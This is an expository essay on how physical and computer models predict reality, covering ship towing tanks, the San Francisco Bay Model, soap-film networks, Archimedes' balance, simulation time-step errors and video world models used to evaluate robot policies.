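Naval architects measure the resistance of a new hull by towing a model of it along a tank. For a hull of a given shape, the resistance R depends on the ship's speed V, its length L, the density ρ and viscosity μ of the water, and gravity g. (Viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists being sheared.) That makes six quantities and three basic units, so there are three dimensionless numbers:

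resistance coefficient: C = R / (½ρV²S)

Froude number: Fr = V / √(gL)

Reynolds number: Re = ρVL / μ

S is the area of the hull under water. According to the theorem, a model with the same Froude and Reynolds numbers as the ship also has the same resistance coefficient.

The Froude number governs the waves a ship makes. At speed V, their length is 2πV²/g, so at 10 metres per second they are 64 metres long, and about one and a half of them fit along a 100-metre hull. The Reynolds number governs the friction between the water and the hull.

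Suppose the model of this ship is 4 metres long, a scale of 1:25. To match the ship's Froude number, the model must move at one fifth (1/√25) of the ship's speed, but to match its Reynolds number in the same water, the model must move 25 times as fast as the ship.

| | Ship | Model that matches the waves | Model that matches the friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (m) | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 2 | 250 |
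| Froude number | 0.32 | 0.32 | 40 |
| Reynolds number | 1 billion | 8 million | 1 billion |

A speed of 250 metres per second is about that of an airliner. Even if a tank could reach it, the waves would be wrong. To match both numbers at 2 metres per second, the tank would need a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density was 1/125 that of water. Mercury's ratio is still about 1/9 that of water.

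The English engineer William Froude found a way round this in the 1870s. He matched only the waves, and corrected the friction by calculation. Modern tanks often calculate it with a formula that the International Towing Tank Conference adopted in 1957:

friction coefficient = 0.075 / (log₁₀Re − 2)²

This gives 0.0031 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship. Suppose that the ship has 2,000 square metres of hull under water, so the model has 3.2, and that both are in fresh water. The calculation then has four steps:

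1. Tow the model at 2 metres per second and measure its total resistance. Say it is 32 newtons.
2. Use the formula to calculate the friction on the model, which is 20 newtons. The other 12 newtons come mostly from making waves.
3. Scale up the 12 newtons. With equal Froude numbers, this force grows as the cube of the length, so the ship's share is 12 × 25³, or 187,500 newtons.
4. Use the formula again to calculate the friction on the ship, which is about 153,000 newtons, and add it. The total is about 340,000 newtons.

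Someone who took the model literally would multiply all 32 newtons by 25³ and get 500,000 newtons. The shipyard would then fit an engine nearly 50% more powerful than the ship needs. This calculation is an example of the complicated key Frigg and Nguyen had in mind for model boats.

Froude got his friction figures from separate tests, in which he towed flat planks of different lengths and surfaces. His method assumes that a curved hull has the same friction as a flat surface, and that friction and waves don't affect each other. Neither assumption is quite true, so the method needed a test on a real ship. In 1871 Froude had HMS *Greyhound*, a warship about 52 metres long, towed at sea, and measured the pull on the rope. The result agreed well with the prediction from a model once he allowed for the roughness of the ship's copper-covered bottom.

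Water flows along most of a ship's hull in a turbulent layer, but near the bow of a small model it may flow smoothly, with less friction than the formula assumes. Tank operators therefore attach a row of small studs or a wire near the model's bow to make the flow turbulent. The ship has no such studs or wire, but adding them makes the model's resistance a better guide to the ship's.

### San Francisco Bay in a warehouse

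The US Army Corps of Engineers used the same technique in a much larger model, of San Francisco Bay. It built the Bay Model in 1956 and 1957 in a former shipbuilding warehouse in Sausalito, mainly to test proposals for dams. The best known was the Reber Plan, which would have turned two arms of the bay into freshwater lakes. *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model* (Day, 2003) describes a model of 286 concrete slabs, each 12 feet square, covering 1.5 acres. These figures include a section for the river delta, which the Corps added about ten years later.

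Horizontal distances in the model are 1/1000 of the real ones, but depths and heights are 1/100, so everything is ten times too tall for its width. The bay is about 6 metres deep on average, and its tides have a range of little more than a metre. At 1:1000 in every direction, the water would be 6 millimetres deep and the tide would be about 1 millimetre. Surface tension would matter, and small errors in the concrete would obscure the tide. At 1:100 in every direction, the model would cover 150 acres. Electronic Design's *An Analog Hydraulic Model You Really Need to See* explains that the distortion kept the model to a practical size with enough vertical detail.

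The speed of the model's clock follows from these two scales. A tide is a very long wave, and such a wave travels through water of depth h at a speed of √(gh). Depths in the model are 1/100 of the real ones, so the wave travels at 1/10 of its real speed. It has 1/1000 of the distance to cover, so it takes

(1/1000) / (1/10) = 1/100

of the time. In San Francisco, two high tides and two low tides take 24 hours and 50 minutes. In the model they take 14.9 minutes, which is the figure that the geographer Elrick gives. A month of tides takes 7.2 hours. River flow depends on width, depth and speed, so the scale for it is 1/1000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one millionth. A winter flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second becomes 1 litre per second.

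The distortion would also make the friction too weak. The water's surface slopes ten times as steeply in the model as in the bay, so gravity pushes each kilogram of water ten times as hard. The drag on each kilogram must also be ten times as large for the currents to run at a tenth of their real speed. But the drag from the bottom depends on the square of the speed divided by the depth, and the squared speed and the depth are both 1/100 of their real values. A bottom with the same drag coefficient as the real one would therefore supply only a tenth of the necessary drag. The designers set copper strips in the concrete to slow the water, and adjusted them until the tides and currents matched measurements from the bay.

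The strips probably also helped keep the flow turbulent by stirring the water. According to the US Army Engineer Waterways Experiment Station, a water model can have a lower Reynolds number than its target and still be similar to it, provided that the Froude numbers match and the flow stays turbulent. In a rough channel, unlike along a smooth hull, drag hardly depends on the Reynolds number once the flow is fully turbulent. The Bay Model's Reynolds number, using depth as the length, is 1/1000 of the real one. A current of 1 metre per second in a channel 10 metres deep has a Reynolds number of 10 million, which becomes 10,000 in the model and is still turbulent. In shallows 2 metres deep with a current of 0.2 metres per second, it falls from 400,000 to 400, and at that value water tends to flow in smooth layers unless something stirs it.

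Engineers call the process of adjusting such a model *verification*. *Coastal Hydraulic Models* (Hudson, Herrmann and colleagues, 1979) defines it as changing the model until it reproduces measurements from the real site, and normally checking it against at least two separate sets of them. The second set matters because, with enough copper strips, an engineer could make almost any model fit one record of the tides. Hudson and colleagues also treat tides, currents, salinity, sediment build-up and the spread of dye as separate things to verify, and a model that reproduces the tides may still get the salinity wrong.

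Testing a dam was harder because there were no measured tides from a dammed bay to compare with the model's. The Corps had tuned the strips to the currents of the existing bay, and the dams would have changed those currents, so the predictions relied on the strips working about as well under the new conditions. Day reports that the Reber Plan would not have saved the 2.4 million acre-feet of fresh water its supporters claimed, and would have caused tides of 15 feet, compared with about 4 to 4½ feet in the existing bay. An error in the friction could have changed the 15-foot figure somewhat, but the error would have had to be very large for the plan to be safe. There is also some evidence that such models could predict events that nobody had tuned them to. Elrick reports that the Corps's model of the Mississippi basin successfully predicted the extent of flooding in 1952.

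The Bay Model left out wind, so it was less reliable about anything that depended on wind. Smith (1987), in *A Review of Circulation and Mixing Studies of San Francisco Bay, California*, explains that strong summer winds stir the shallows almost daily. Steady winds also drive currents at the surface and opposite currents deep in the channels. Engineers used the model to follow oil spills, but oil floats, so wind affects it more than it affects almost anything else in the bay. The model could show where the tide would carry the oil on a calm day.

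Mixing was another difficulty. *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II)*, an engineering manual, explains that smaller distorted models of harbours reproduce how currents carry dissolved substances but not how turbulence spreads them locally. In the Bay Model, water rises and sinks at its real speed but moves horizontally at a tenth of its real speed. The Corps nevertheless used the model to study how far salt would travel up the delta after dredging or the diversion of fresh water. These results depended more on verification than the tidal results did, because mixing affects how far the salt travels.

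Some of the model's inaccuracies would matter only if it were used as a map. According to Pacific Standard's *The Fitness of Physical Models*, the builders turned the delta by 45 degrees to fit it into the warehouse. This changes the rivers' compass direction but not their length or depth, which affect the tide much more. Corps models of the Delaware River and New York Harbor also had artificial bends.

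The Corps stopped using the Bay Model for research around 2000, after computer programs had replaced it. Elrick notes that the newer programs still use data from the model, so they may contain some of its errors.

### Soap films and the shortest network

Some physical models stand for mathematical problems instead of real places. A *Steiner tree*, for example, is the shortest network of roads connecting several towns, where roads may meet at junctions outside the towns. To find one with soap, we put a pin for each town between two parallel glass plates, dip the plates in soapy water and lift them out. A film forms between the pins. Surface tension pulls the film towards a smaller area, and since the plates are a fixed distance apart, a smaller area means a shorter network.

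The trouble is that the film stops shrinking when no *small* change would make it shorter. Four pins at the corners of a rectangle 1 unit high and 1.2 units wide are enough to show this. Three films meet at each junction, at angles of 120 degrees, and there are two ways to arrange them:

| Network | Total length |
|---|---|
| Two junctions joined by a horizontal bar | 1.2 + 1 × √3 = 2.93 |
| Two junctions joined by a vertical bar | 1 + 1.2 × √3 = 3.08 |
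| Two diagonals that cross in the middle | 3.12 |
| Three sides of the rectangle | 3.2 |

The network with the horizontal bar is the shortest, with a length of 2.93, but a film that forms with a vertical bar, with a length of 3.08, stays that way. To switch, its two junctions would have to merge into a single crossing, and the shortest network with a single crossing is the pair of diagonals, with a length of 3.12. The film would have to lengthen before it could shorten, and surface tension opposes lengthening.

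The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried the method after reading a paper that used it to argue that P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this is false. The paper argued that soap films find Steiner trees quickly, that the films obey classical physics, and that a computer can simulate classical physics efficiently. Since finding Steiner trees is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, computers could then solve all those problems quickly. In an online discussion of the paper, someone offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which a soap film failed to find the shortest network.

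Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), describes doing the experiment with two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, inch-long pieces of copper rod and a tub of soapy water. He tried three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually but not always formed the shortest network, and it failed more often with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs again could produce an entirely different network. Some films didn't connect all the pegs, and others contained a closed triangle, which a shortest network can't have, because removing one side would leave everything connected. Sometimes a film started in a poor arrangement and slowly improved, which could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

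Even a perfect apparatus could give the wrong answer. Aaronson compares the film to a rock stuck in a mountain crevice, which could reach a lower place if it first rolled uphill, but doesn't. The rectangle shows the same problem with exact lengths. The argument against the film therefore doesn't depend on how often each result occurred, which Aaronson doesn't report, or on whether badly placed pegs or shaky hands caused the failures.

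If a film connects all the pegs, measuring it still reliably shows that a network of that length exists, which is useful to someone who only needs a fairly short one. The film can't establish that no shorter network exists, since that is a claim about all the networks that didn't form. For a handful of pegs, a mathematician can calculate the shortest length for every possible arrangement of junctions and compare them. But the number of arrangements grows very fast as pegs are added, and the film was supposed to make this calculation unnecessary.

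Aaronson expects the same difficulty with proteins, the long molecules in living cells that fold into low-energy shapes. Natural proteins fold reliably, probably because evolution favoured ones that don't get stuck. But a chemist who designed a protein to represent a hard mathematical problem would have no such reason to expect it to fold into the right answer.

### Archimedes' balance

In the third century BC, Archimedes used an imaginary balance to find areas and volumes, and explained how in a letter to Eratosthenes now called the *Method*. His first example is the area between a parabola and a straight line across it. In modern notation, one such area lies between the curve y = x(1 − x) and the x-axis, from x = 0 to x = 1. The curve reaches its greatest height, 1/4, at x = 1/2.

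Archimedes compares this shape with a triangle bounded by the base, the vertical line at x = 0, and the line y = 1 − x, which is tangent to the curve at its right-hand end. The triangle has an area of 1/2. At each x, a vertical line across the triangle has length 1 − x, and one across the curved shape has length x(1 − x).

Now imagine a balance with its pivot at x = 0. Two weights on opposite sides balance if weight times distance from the pivot is the same for both. Leave the triangle's line where it is, at distance x, and hang the curved shape's line on the other side at distance 1. They balance, because

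(1 − x) × x = x(1 − x) × 1

This is true for every x, so the whole triangle, left in place, balances the whole curved shape hung at distance 1. A triangle balances as if all its weight were at its centre of gravity, which here is at distance 1/3. The area of the curved shape is therefore

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

This is correct. It is also 4/3 of the area of the largest triangle that fits inside the curve, which is how Archimedes stated the result.

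Archimedes told Eratosthenes that this kind of argument did not prove the result, although it made a proof easier to find. One gap is that a line has no thickness and so no area or weight, and it isn't clear what adding up all the lines means. In the 17th century, Evangelista Torricelli showed how such reasoning can go wrong. Suppose a rectangle is 2 units wide and 1 unit high, with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. From every point on the diagonal, a vertical line runs down to the bottom edge and a horizontal line runs across to the left edge. The horizontal line is always twice as long as the vertical one. The vertical lines fill the triangle below the diagonal and the horizontal lines fill the triangle above it, so by this reasoning the upper triangle should have twice the area of the lower one, but the two areas are equal.

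The mistake is in the spacing of the lines. If we mark points at equal steps along the diagonal, the vertical lines are twice as far apart as the horizontal ones, which exactly makes up for their being half as long. Archimedes' argument avoids this because it compares two vertical lines at the same x, so their spacing is equal. But someone who didn't think about the spacing couldn't use the balance to tell the two cases apart.

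Archimedes gave a geometric proof of the area in another work, *Quadrature of the Parabola*. He put the largest possible triangle inside the curve, which here has an area of 1/8, then a smaller triangle in each of the two gaps that remained, and so on. The new triangles at each stage add a quarter of the area added at the stage before:

1/8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1/8 × 4/3 = 1/6

He then showed that the area could be neither more nor less than this. The same work also contains a proof that uses a balance, but with strips that have width instead of lines. This suggests that he distrusted the lines more than the balance.

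Galileo is said to have used a real balance on a similar problem. He wanted to compare the area of a wheel with the area under one arch of a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the wheel's rim as it rolls. He cut both shapes out of the same sheet of material and weighed them. The arch weighed about three times as much as the wheel, but Galileo suspected that the true ratio was not a whole number. Weighing could not rule this out, because no scale can distinguish exactly 3 from a number extremely close to it. Gilles de Roberval and Torricelli later proved that the ratio is exactly 3.

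## Computer simulators, programmed and learned

A computer program that starts from the right equations can still produce artifacts, because it has to replace continuous time with steps. For the falling ball, the error was modest and shrank as the steps got smaller. In other systems, the error builds up until the simulation shows something impossible.

### A pendulum that gains energy

Davis and Marcus give the example of a rigid pendulum, a weight on a rod. Without friction, it should reach the same height on every swing. But if a program calculates its motion with the *Euler method*, the kind of rule used for the falling ball, the pendulum swings a little higher each time and eventually goes over the top.

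For small swings, we can calculate how fast this happens. Let θ be the pendulum's angle from the vertical in radians, ω the rate at which the angle changes, and k the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length, g/L. In each step of length Δ, the program calculates

new θ = θ + Δ × ω

new ω = ω − Δ × kθ

The pendulum's energy is proportional to ω² + kθ², where the first term comes from its motion and the second from its height. Putting in the new values gives

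(ω − Δkθ)² + k(θ + Δω)² = (1 + kΔ²)(ω² + kθ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (g/L)Δ². For a pendulum 1 metre long and a step of 0.01 seconds, this is 1.00098, a gain of about a tenth of a percent. There are 100 steps in a second, so the energy doubles in about 7 seconds. A simulated pendulum that starts out swinging 10 degrees to each side goes over the top after about a minute.

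A smaller step only delays this. If we halve the step, the energy doubles in 14 seconds instead of 7. A better repair, called the *symplectic Euler method*, is to calculate the new ω first and use it, instead of the old one, to calculate the new θ. The energy then stays within about 1.6% of a fixed value, however long the program runs.

The repaired rule is no more accurate for the falling ball, since it makes the heights too low by exactly as much as the original makes them too high. So we can't tell from the size of a rule's error over one step whether its errors will cancel or build up over thousands of steps. Davis and Marcus mention a similar fault in many basic methods for simulating liquids, in which the amount of liquid steadily decreases.

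### Collisions between steps

A program can also miss an event that happens between two steps. In Davis and Marcus's example, you hold one compact disc flat and drop another onto it from 1 metre above. The falling disc reaches the lower one at about 4.4 metres per second. Each disc is 1.2 millimetres thick, so if nothing stopped the falling disc, the two would overlap for 2.4 millimetres of its fall, or about half a millisecond. A program that checks for overlaps only at each step can miss the collision if its steps are longer than that. (Davis and Marcus give a stricter limit of a third of a millisecond.) At 60 steps per second, a common rate in video games, the disc falls 7 centimetres per step, and the program would detect the collision only about one time in 30.

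The program could instead calculate exactly when the next collision will happen. Davis and Marcus note that this can be extremely hard, and that when they wrote, nobody knew whether an algorithm could always do it for rotating objects.

Physics engines in real use have made this sort of mistake. In *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, Boeing (2009) used seven engines to simulate dropping 64 small spheres into an upside-down pyramid. At 100 steps per second, three engines let spheres fall through the walls, though one of them lost only a single sphere. At 15 steps per second a fourth engine failed, while another still passed at 5. Boeing warns that two of the failures may have come from how those engines handled the pyramid's surface, and that the engines might pass a differently written test.

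### Three spheres and one submarine

Boeing and the roboticist Thomas Bräunl also tested what happens when three spheres are dropped exactly on top of one another. In all seven engines, the spheres formed a stack.

The engines had solved their equations correctly. If the centres of the spheres are exactly in a vertical line, no force pushes any of them sideways, so they stay where they are. But the balance is unstable. For spheres 20 centimetres across, a misalignment of one nanometre would grow to a centimetre in about three seconds, and nobody can place real spheres that precisely. Boeing attributes the failure to the engines' lack of random disturbance. A smaller time step would not help, because the sideways force would still be exactly zero.

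Boeing's other tests showed that an engineer can't solve the problem by choosing the best engine:

| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| A ball in free fall | Novodex | Newton |
| A box on a slope, held by friction | Newton | True Axis |
| A hanging chain of linked spheres | ODE | Newton |
| Three stacked spheres | None | All seven |

Simulating a walking robot requires accurate friction under its feet and accurate joints in its legs. The Newton engine was best at friction, but its errors with the chain averaged 30 times those of the other engines. Boeing remarks that it would be hard to say which kind of error matters more to the robot's walk.

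Simulators can disagree much more when the simulated object reacts to its surroundings. Davis and Marcus reproduce a later result by Boeing and Bräunl, in which three simulators predicted the path of a submarine robot trying to follow a wall. The paths were radically different, although all three came from what Boeing and Bräunl call "valid and accepted fluid simulation methods".

In Boeing's version of the task, the robot measures its distance from the wall by sonar and steers to stay 1 metre away. A small error in the force of the water changes the distance, which changes the steering, which changes the next distance. This loop can correct the error or amplify it, depending on how the controller responds.

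Each way of simulating the water also has its own faults. One treats the water as a collection of particles, which can bunch up between the robot and the wall and push the robot away too hard. Another divides the water into a grid, which gives smooth objects jagged edges and can't produce splashes. A third applies drag and lift directly to the robot, but ignores how the nearby wall affects the water. An engineer who saw only one of the robot's three simulated paths couldn't tell that the choice of method had determined it.

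### A false term that helps

A programmer can sometimes make a simulation more reliable by adding something false. The philosopher Eric Winsberg's example is *artificial viscosity*, which the mathematicians John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer introduced in 1950 to simulate shock waves.

A shock wave, such as the blast from an explosion, is a layer in which the air pressure jumps. The layer is a few mean free paths thick, or a few hundred nanometres, so a program that divides the air into cells a millimetre wide can't represent it. In a real shock, friction within the gas turns some of its kinetic energy into heat. If the program has no way to do this, the simulated gas behind the shock oscillates violently.

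Von Neumann and Richtmyer's solution was to add an extra pressure wherever the gas is being squeezed quickly:

q = ρ(cΔx)²(du/dx)²

Here ρ is the density of the gas, u is its velocity, Δx is the width of a cell, and c is a number that sets how many cells the shock covers. The extra pressure q is zero where the gas isn't being squeezed. It depends on the cell width, so it doesn't correspond to any property of air. It spreads the shock over several cells, which makes the shock about ten thousand times too thick.

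The shock's speed and the size of the jump still come out right. To see why, imagine moving along with the shock. Gas flows in on one side with density ρ₁, velocity u₁ and pressure p₁, and flows out on the other with density ρ₂, velocity u₂ and pressure p₂. Mass and momentum must balance:

ρ₁u₁ = ρ₂u₂

p₁ + ρ₁u₁² = p₂ + ρ₂u₂²

Energy must balance too, which gives a third equation. None of the three contains the viscosity, because viscosity acts only where the velocity changes, which is inside the layer. The jump is therefore the same for any amount of viscosity, as long as the layer is thin compared with everything else in the simulation. A shock that travels through air at twice the speed of sound multiplies the pressure by 4.5 and the density by 2.7, whether it is 300 nanometres thick or 4 millimetres.

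Winsberg concludes that a modelling assumption can be reliable without being true. Someone who knows the three equations can trust the simulated pressure and ignore the thickness, but no one can use the simulation to learn what happens to molecules inside the shock.

A false term needs this kind of justification. The Newton engine also contained a false term, an extra damping that slowed moving objects. In Boeing's free-fall test, the damping acted like unwanted air resistance, and the engine's error was more than 40 times that of the symplectic Euler method. A ball falling in a vacuum should lose no energy, but the damping removed some, so no conservation law kept the result accurate.

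### Searching inside a simulator

An engineer who tests a few designs in a simulator may never encounter its worst errors. A program that searches for the design with the highest simulated score is much more likely to encounter them, because an error that raises a design's score makes that design more likely to be chosen.

Suppose 1,000 robot designs would all really score 100 points, and the simulator's errors are typically about 5 points in either direction. The average simulated score will be very close to 100, but the best will be about 116, and all 16 extra points will be error. With 10,000 designs, the best would score about 119. Simulating the winner again wouldn't reveal the error, because the simulator would repeat it.

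The harm is smaller if the designs really differ. If their true scores typically vary by 15 points, the top-scoring design of 1,000 appears to score about 151 but really scores about 146. These figures assume that very large errors are rare, but a bug in a physics engine can produce one.

In a well-known case from the 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim, by repeatedly keeping the fastest and varying their bodies and movements. Some of them moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Fast movements made the errors in the Euler method's time steps add up, so the creatures gained energy from nowhere.

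The pendulum's formula suggests why twitching worked so well. For anything that swings or vibrates, k is proportional to the square of its frequency. The 1-metre pendulum swings back and forth once every 2 seconds, and its energy doubles in 7 seconds. A part that vibrates ten times as fast gains about a hundred times as much energy per step, so its energy doubles in 0.07 seconds. Slow movements would have looked almost normal, so a few test runs with slow creatures could easily have missed the problem.

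Learning programs have the same tendency. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) describes their use of simulation artifacts to achieve goals as a known problem. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the *reality gap*. Muratore's *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* traces the gap to physical effects that the programmer left out, wrong values for quantities such as friction, and errors from simulating time in discrete steps.

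Boeing measured how the gap between simulation and reality affects a walking robot. A search program evolved eight gaits for a two-legged robot, each in a single simulator. Only two worked at all on the real robot, and one of those sometimes managed half a step before falling. The other was evolved in the ODE engine, but a second gait evolved in ODE failed. All eight gaits evolved in several simulators at once worked on the robot, and six of them did about as well as a hand-designed gait.

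An experienced engineer can often recognise an unrealistic result and change the design. An automatic search lacks that experience, as Boeing points out, so it uses the simulator's results as if they were all correct.

### Simulators learned from video

For some familiar processes, nobody has good equations to program. Davis and Marcus give cutting as an example. Most people know what happens if you use scissors on firewood, but a model of it would be hard to find in the engineering literature. A newer kind of simulator learns from recordings, so it doesn't need equations. A *video model* is a neural network trained to predict how videos continue. Given a picture of a ball at the top of a ramp, it generates the frames that follow. Researchers who use such a network to predict what will happen in the world often call it a *world model*.

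In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) compared generated videos with real ones. They filmed 8-second videos of 66 physical events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the middle. They gave a model either the first 3 seconds or only the last frame of those 3 seconds, usually with a written description, and had it generate the remaining 5 seconds.

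Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, measures whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount, and how closely the pixels match. Since an experiment never goes exactly the same way twice, they filmed two takes of each. The areas where something moved overlapped by only 68% between the two real takes. They set the scale so that a second real take would score 100.

The best of the eight models tested, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10, although its videos looked the most real. A language model asked to pick the generated video out of each pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Across the eight models, realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated. In one video by another model, Runway Gen 3, every frame looks convincing, but when a burning match touches water,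 a candle appears from nowhere, already lit by the match.

VideoPoet correctly showed paint smearing on glass, and Runway Gen 3 correctly showed red liquid pouring over a rubber duck. Neither model correctly showed a ball falling into a crate or a knife cutting a tangerine, so learning from video had not yet solved the problem of cutting.

A low score doesn't always mean bad physics, however. Sora often cut to a new camera angle, which the benchmark counts as movement in the wrong place. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, examined the benchmark itself and found that 69 of its 198 test videos had unclear or incorrect descriptions. In 59, something irrelevant to the experiment, such as a moving piece of apparatus, affected the score. They corrected these problems, changed how the score is calculated, and tested six newer models under both versions:

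| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, partly because irrelevant movement had helped its original score more than the other models' scores. P-Video fell from fourth to last. Of the 15 pairs of models, 4 changed order. Sora 2's score doubled, mainly because the new descriptions included clearer instructions to keep the camera still. All six models are far from matching a second real take in both versions of the test, but the best model is different in each.

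### Testing robots in generated video

Engineers who only need a video model to make comparisons can use it without trusting it to get every event right. Testing a robot's *policy*, the program that chooses its movements, normally takes hundreds of trials on real machines. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the machines with Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2, further trained on recordings of robots.

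The simulation starts with real pictures from the robot's four cameras. The policy uses them to select the robot's next movements, the video model generates what the cameras would then show, and the policy responds to the new pictures. After 8 seconds, a person decides whether the robot in the video succeeded. The researchers did this for eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They then compared the results with trials on real two-armed robots. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

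The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones, but the simulated rates were too low. The same was true when the researchers changed the scenes. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. But it underestimated how often the robot would succeed.

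To measure errors in the ranking, the researchers found, for each condition, the largest real difference in success between it and any condition the simulator placed on the wrong side of it, then averaged these differences. For the changed scenes the average was 6 percentage points, so the conditions the simulator misordered generally had similar real success rates.

A simulator can still rank policies correctly if its errors affect every policy in the same way. Suppose it wrongly turns 30% of successes into failures. Three policies with real success rates of 80%, 60% and 40% would then score 56%, 42% and 28%. The order is still right, and an engineer could work out the correction by testing a few policies on real robots. But if the best policy lost half of its successes because it depends more on delicate contact with objects, which the simulator handles badly, it would score 40% and fall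 to second place.

The model was weak at simulating contact. Choromanski and colleagues report that it struggled with small objects, and they show a video in which a new object appears while the gripper is touching something else. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found a similar pattern in another simulator, which reproduced the robot arm's movements closely and preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble with how objects responded. The Veo study tested eight versions of one policy, so the simulator's errors probably affected them in similar ways.

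Scoring the videos can introduce a further error. Quevedo and colleagues used an AI model as the judge instead of a person. *RoboWorld* (2026) also uses an AI judge, and instructs it to give a score of zero if the video model fails while the robot isn't near the object it is supposed to handle. This counts a simulator mistake as a policy failure, which would make success rates too low even if the judge followed the instructions perfectly.

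The Veo simulator also helped the researchers find dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. In another, it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A simulator with many faults can be useful for this, because engineers can check each danger it suggests. But it can't show that a policy is safe, because engineers won't know to check for the dangers it misses.

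### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Learned simulators can make mistakes that don't come from any rule a programmer wrote. When Motamed and colleagues gave the model Lumiere a video of balls colliding on a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green. Most pool tables are green, and presumably most of those in its training videos were too. When Rädsch and colleagues asked Wan 2.2 to show a rubber duck sitting still on a table, a hand came into the picture and touched it.

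An experiment that Motamed and colleagues cite suggests how such assumptions arise. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple artificial scenes of moving and colliding shapes. The models accurately predicted new scenes that resembled the training scenes, but failed with speeds and sizes outside the training range. They tended to imitate the closest training example, and colour, which has no effect on how the shapes move, mattered more than speed in determining which example was closest.

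We could derive the pendulum program's error from two lines of code, predict when it would become serious, and remove it by swapping those lines. But a video model's assumptions are spread over billions of numbers set by training, and researchers mostly discover them by comparing the model's output with recordings. They also can't easily tell where the model stops being accurate. For example, they can't predict from a good result with paint on glass whether the model will do well with a ball and a crate.

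Programmed simulators can have hidden assumptions too. Boeing found that some engines treated a perfectly aligned stack of cubes as a special case and didn't simulate it, and had to shift the cubes slightly to get a fair test. But the programmers of those engines could have looked up the rule and deleted it.

Users of a learned simulator may not know whether it has changed. A single run of Sora 2 in October 2025 scored 40.6 on the corrected Physics-IQ videos, higher than any of the six models in the table. With the same descriptions, a run in December scored 16.0, and four runs in April 2026 averaged 15.7. An engineer who relied in December on a check made in October would have been using a much worse simulator than the one checked.

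Hybrid simulators keep some of their assumptions in written code. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a driving simulator, OmniDreams, that generates what a car's sensors detect but leaves the traffic and physics to ordinary programs. The same survey warns that a video simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. For example, a policy trained inside the Veo simulator could learn movements that make a missing object appear in the video. Google DeepMind trained the eight policy versions in its study on recordings of real robots, so they couldn't learn such tricks. Veo's accurate ranking of them is therefore weak evidence that it would correctly rank a policy trained inside it.

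## Whether mental simulation can interpret itself

People can also run simulations in their heads. Someone who wonders whether a wardrobe will fit round the bend in a staircase may imagine turning it. Some psychologists think people predict most everyday physical events in roughly this way, even when they aren't aware of picturing anything. Like computer simulations, mental ones can have artifacts, but a person can't look for them by reading the code or switching to a different engine. Could the person tell the true results from the false ones by running more mental simulations, or does that take another kind of knowledge?

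### The physics engine in the head

In 2013, the cognitive scientists Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which would work like the engine in a video game but make approximate, probabilistic predictions. Tomer Ullman and colleagues, including Battaglia and Tenenbaum, developed the idea in 2017 and suggested that evolution could have given infants the basic design.

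The best-known evidence comes from experiments with towers of blocks. In one, Battaglia and colleagues showed people a tower on a screen and asked whether it would fall and, if so, which way. In another, people saw a table with several towers of red and green blocks and judged whether a knock at a certain point would send more red or more green blocks to the floor.

*Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) explains how the theory accounts for such judgments. A person can't see exactly where each block is, so the mind simulates, say, ten slightly different towers that all fit what the person sees. If eight fall, the person judges that the tower has an 80% chance of falling.

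In a tower of two blocks, the upper block stays up if its centre of gravity is above the lower one. If its centre is 1 centimetre inside the lower block's edge, and the person's estimate of its position is typically off by 1 centimetre, about 16% of the imagined towers will fall. About 2% will fall if the centre is 2 centimetres inside the edge, and 84% will if it is 1 centimetre beyond the edge. The model therefore predicts that people will be less sure the closer the centre is to the edge. Davis and Marcus report that people's answers about the towers fitted a model of this kind.

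According to *Life and Understanding*, the program inside that model was ODE, one of the engines in which Boeing's three perfectly aligned spheres stayed standing. The added uncertainty would prevent that mistake, because hardly any of the imagined stacks would be perfectly aligned. But it doesn't account for every human mistake. Davis and Marcus point out that a balance beam is a simple tower, and that people make systematic errors about balance beams that imperfect eyesight can't explain.

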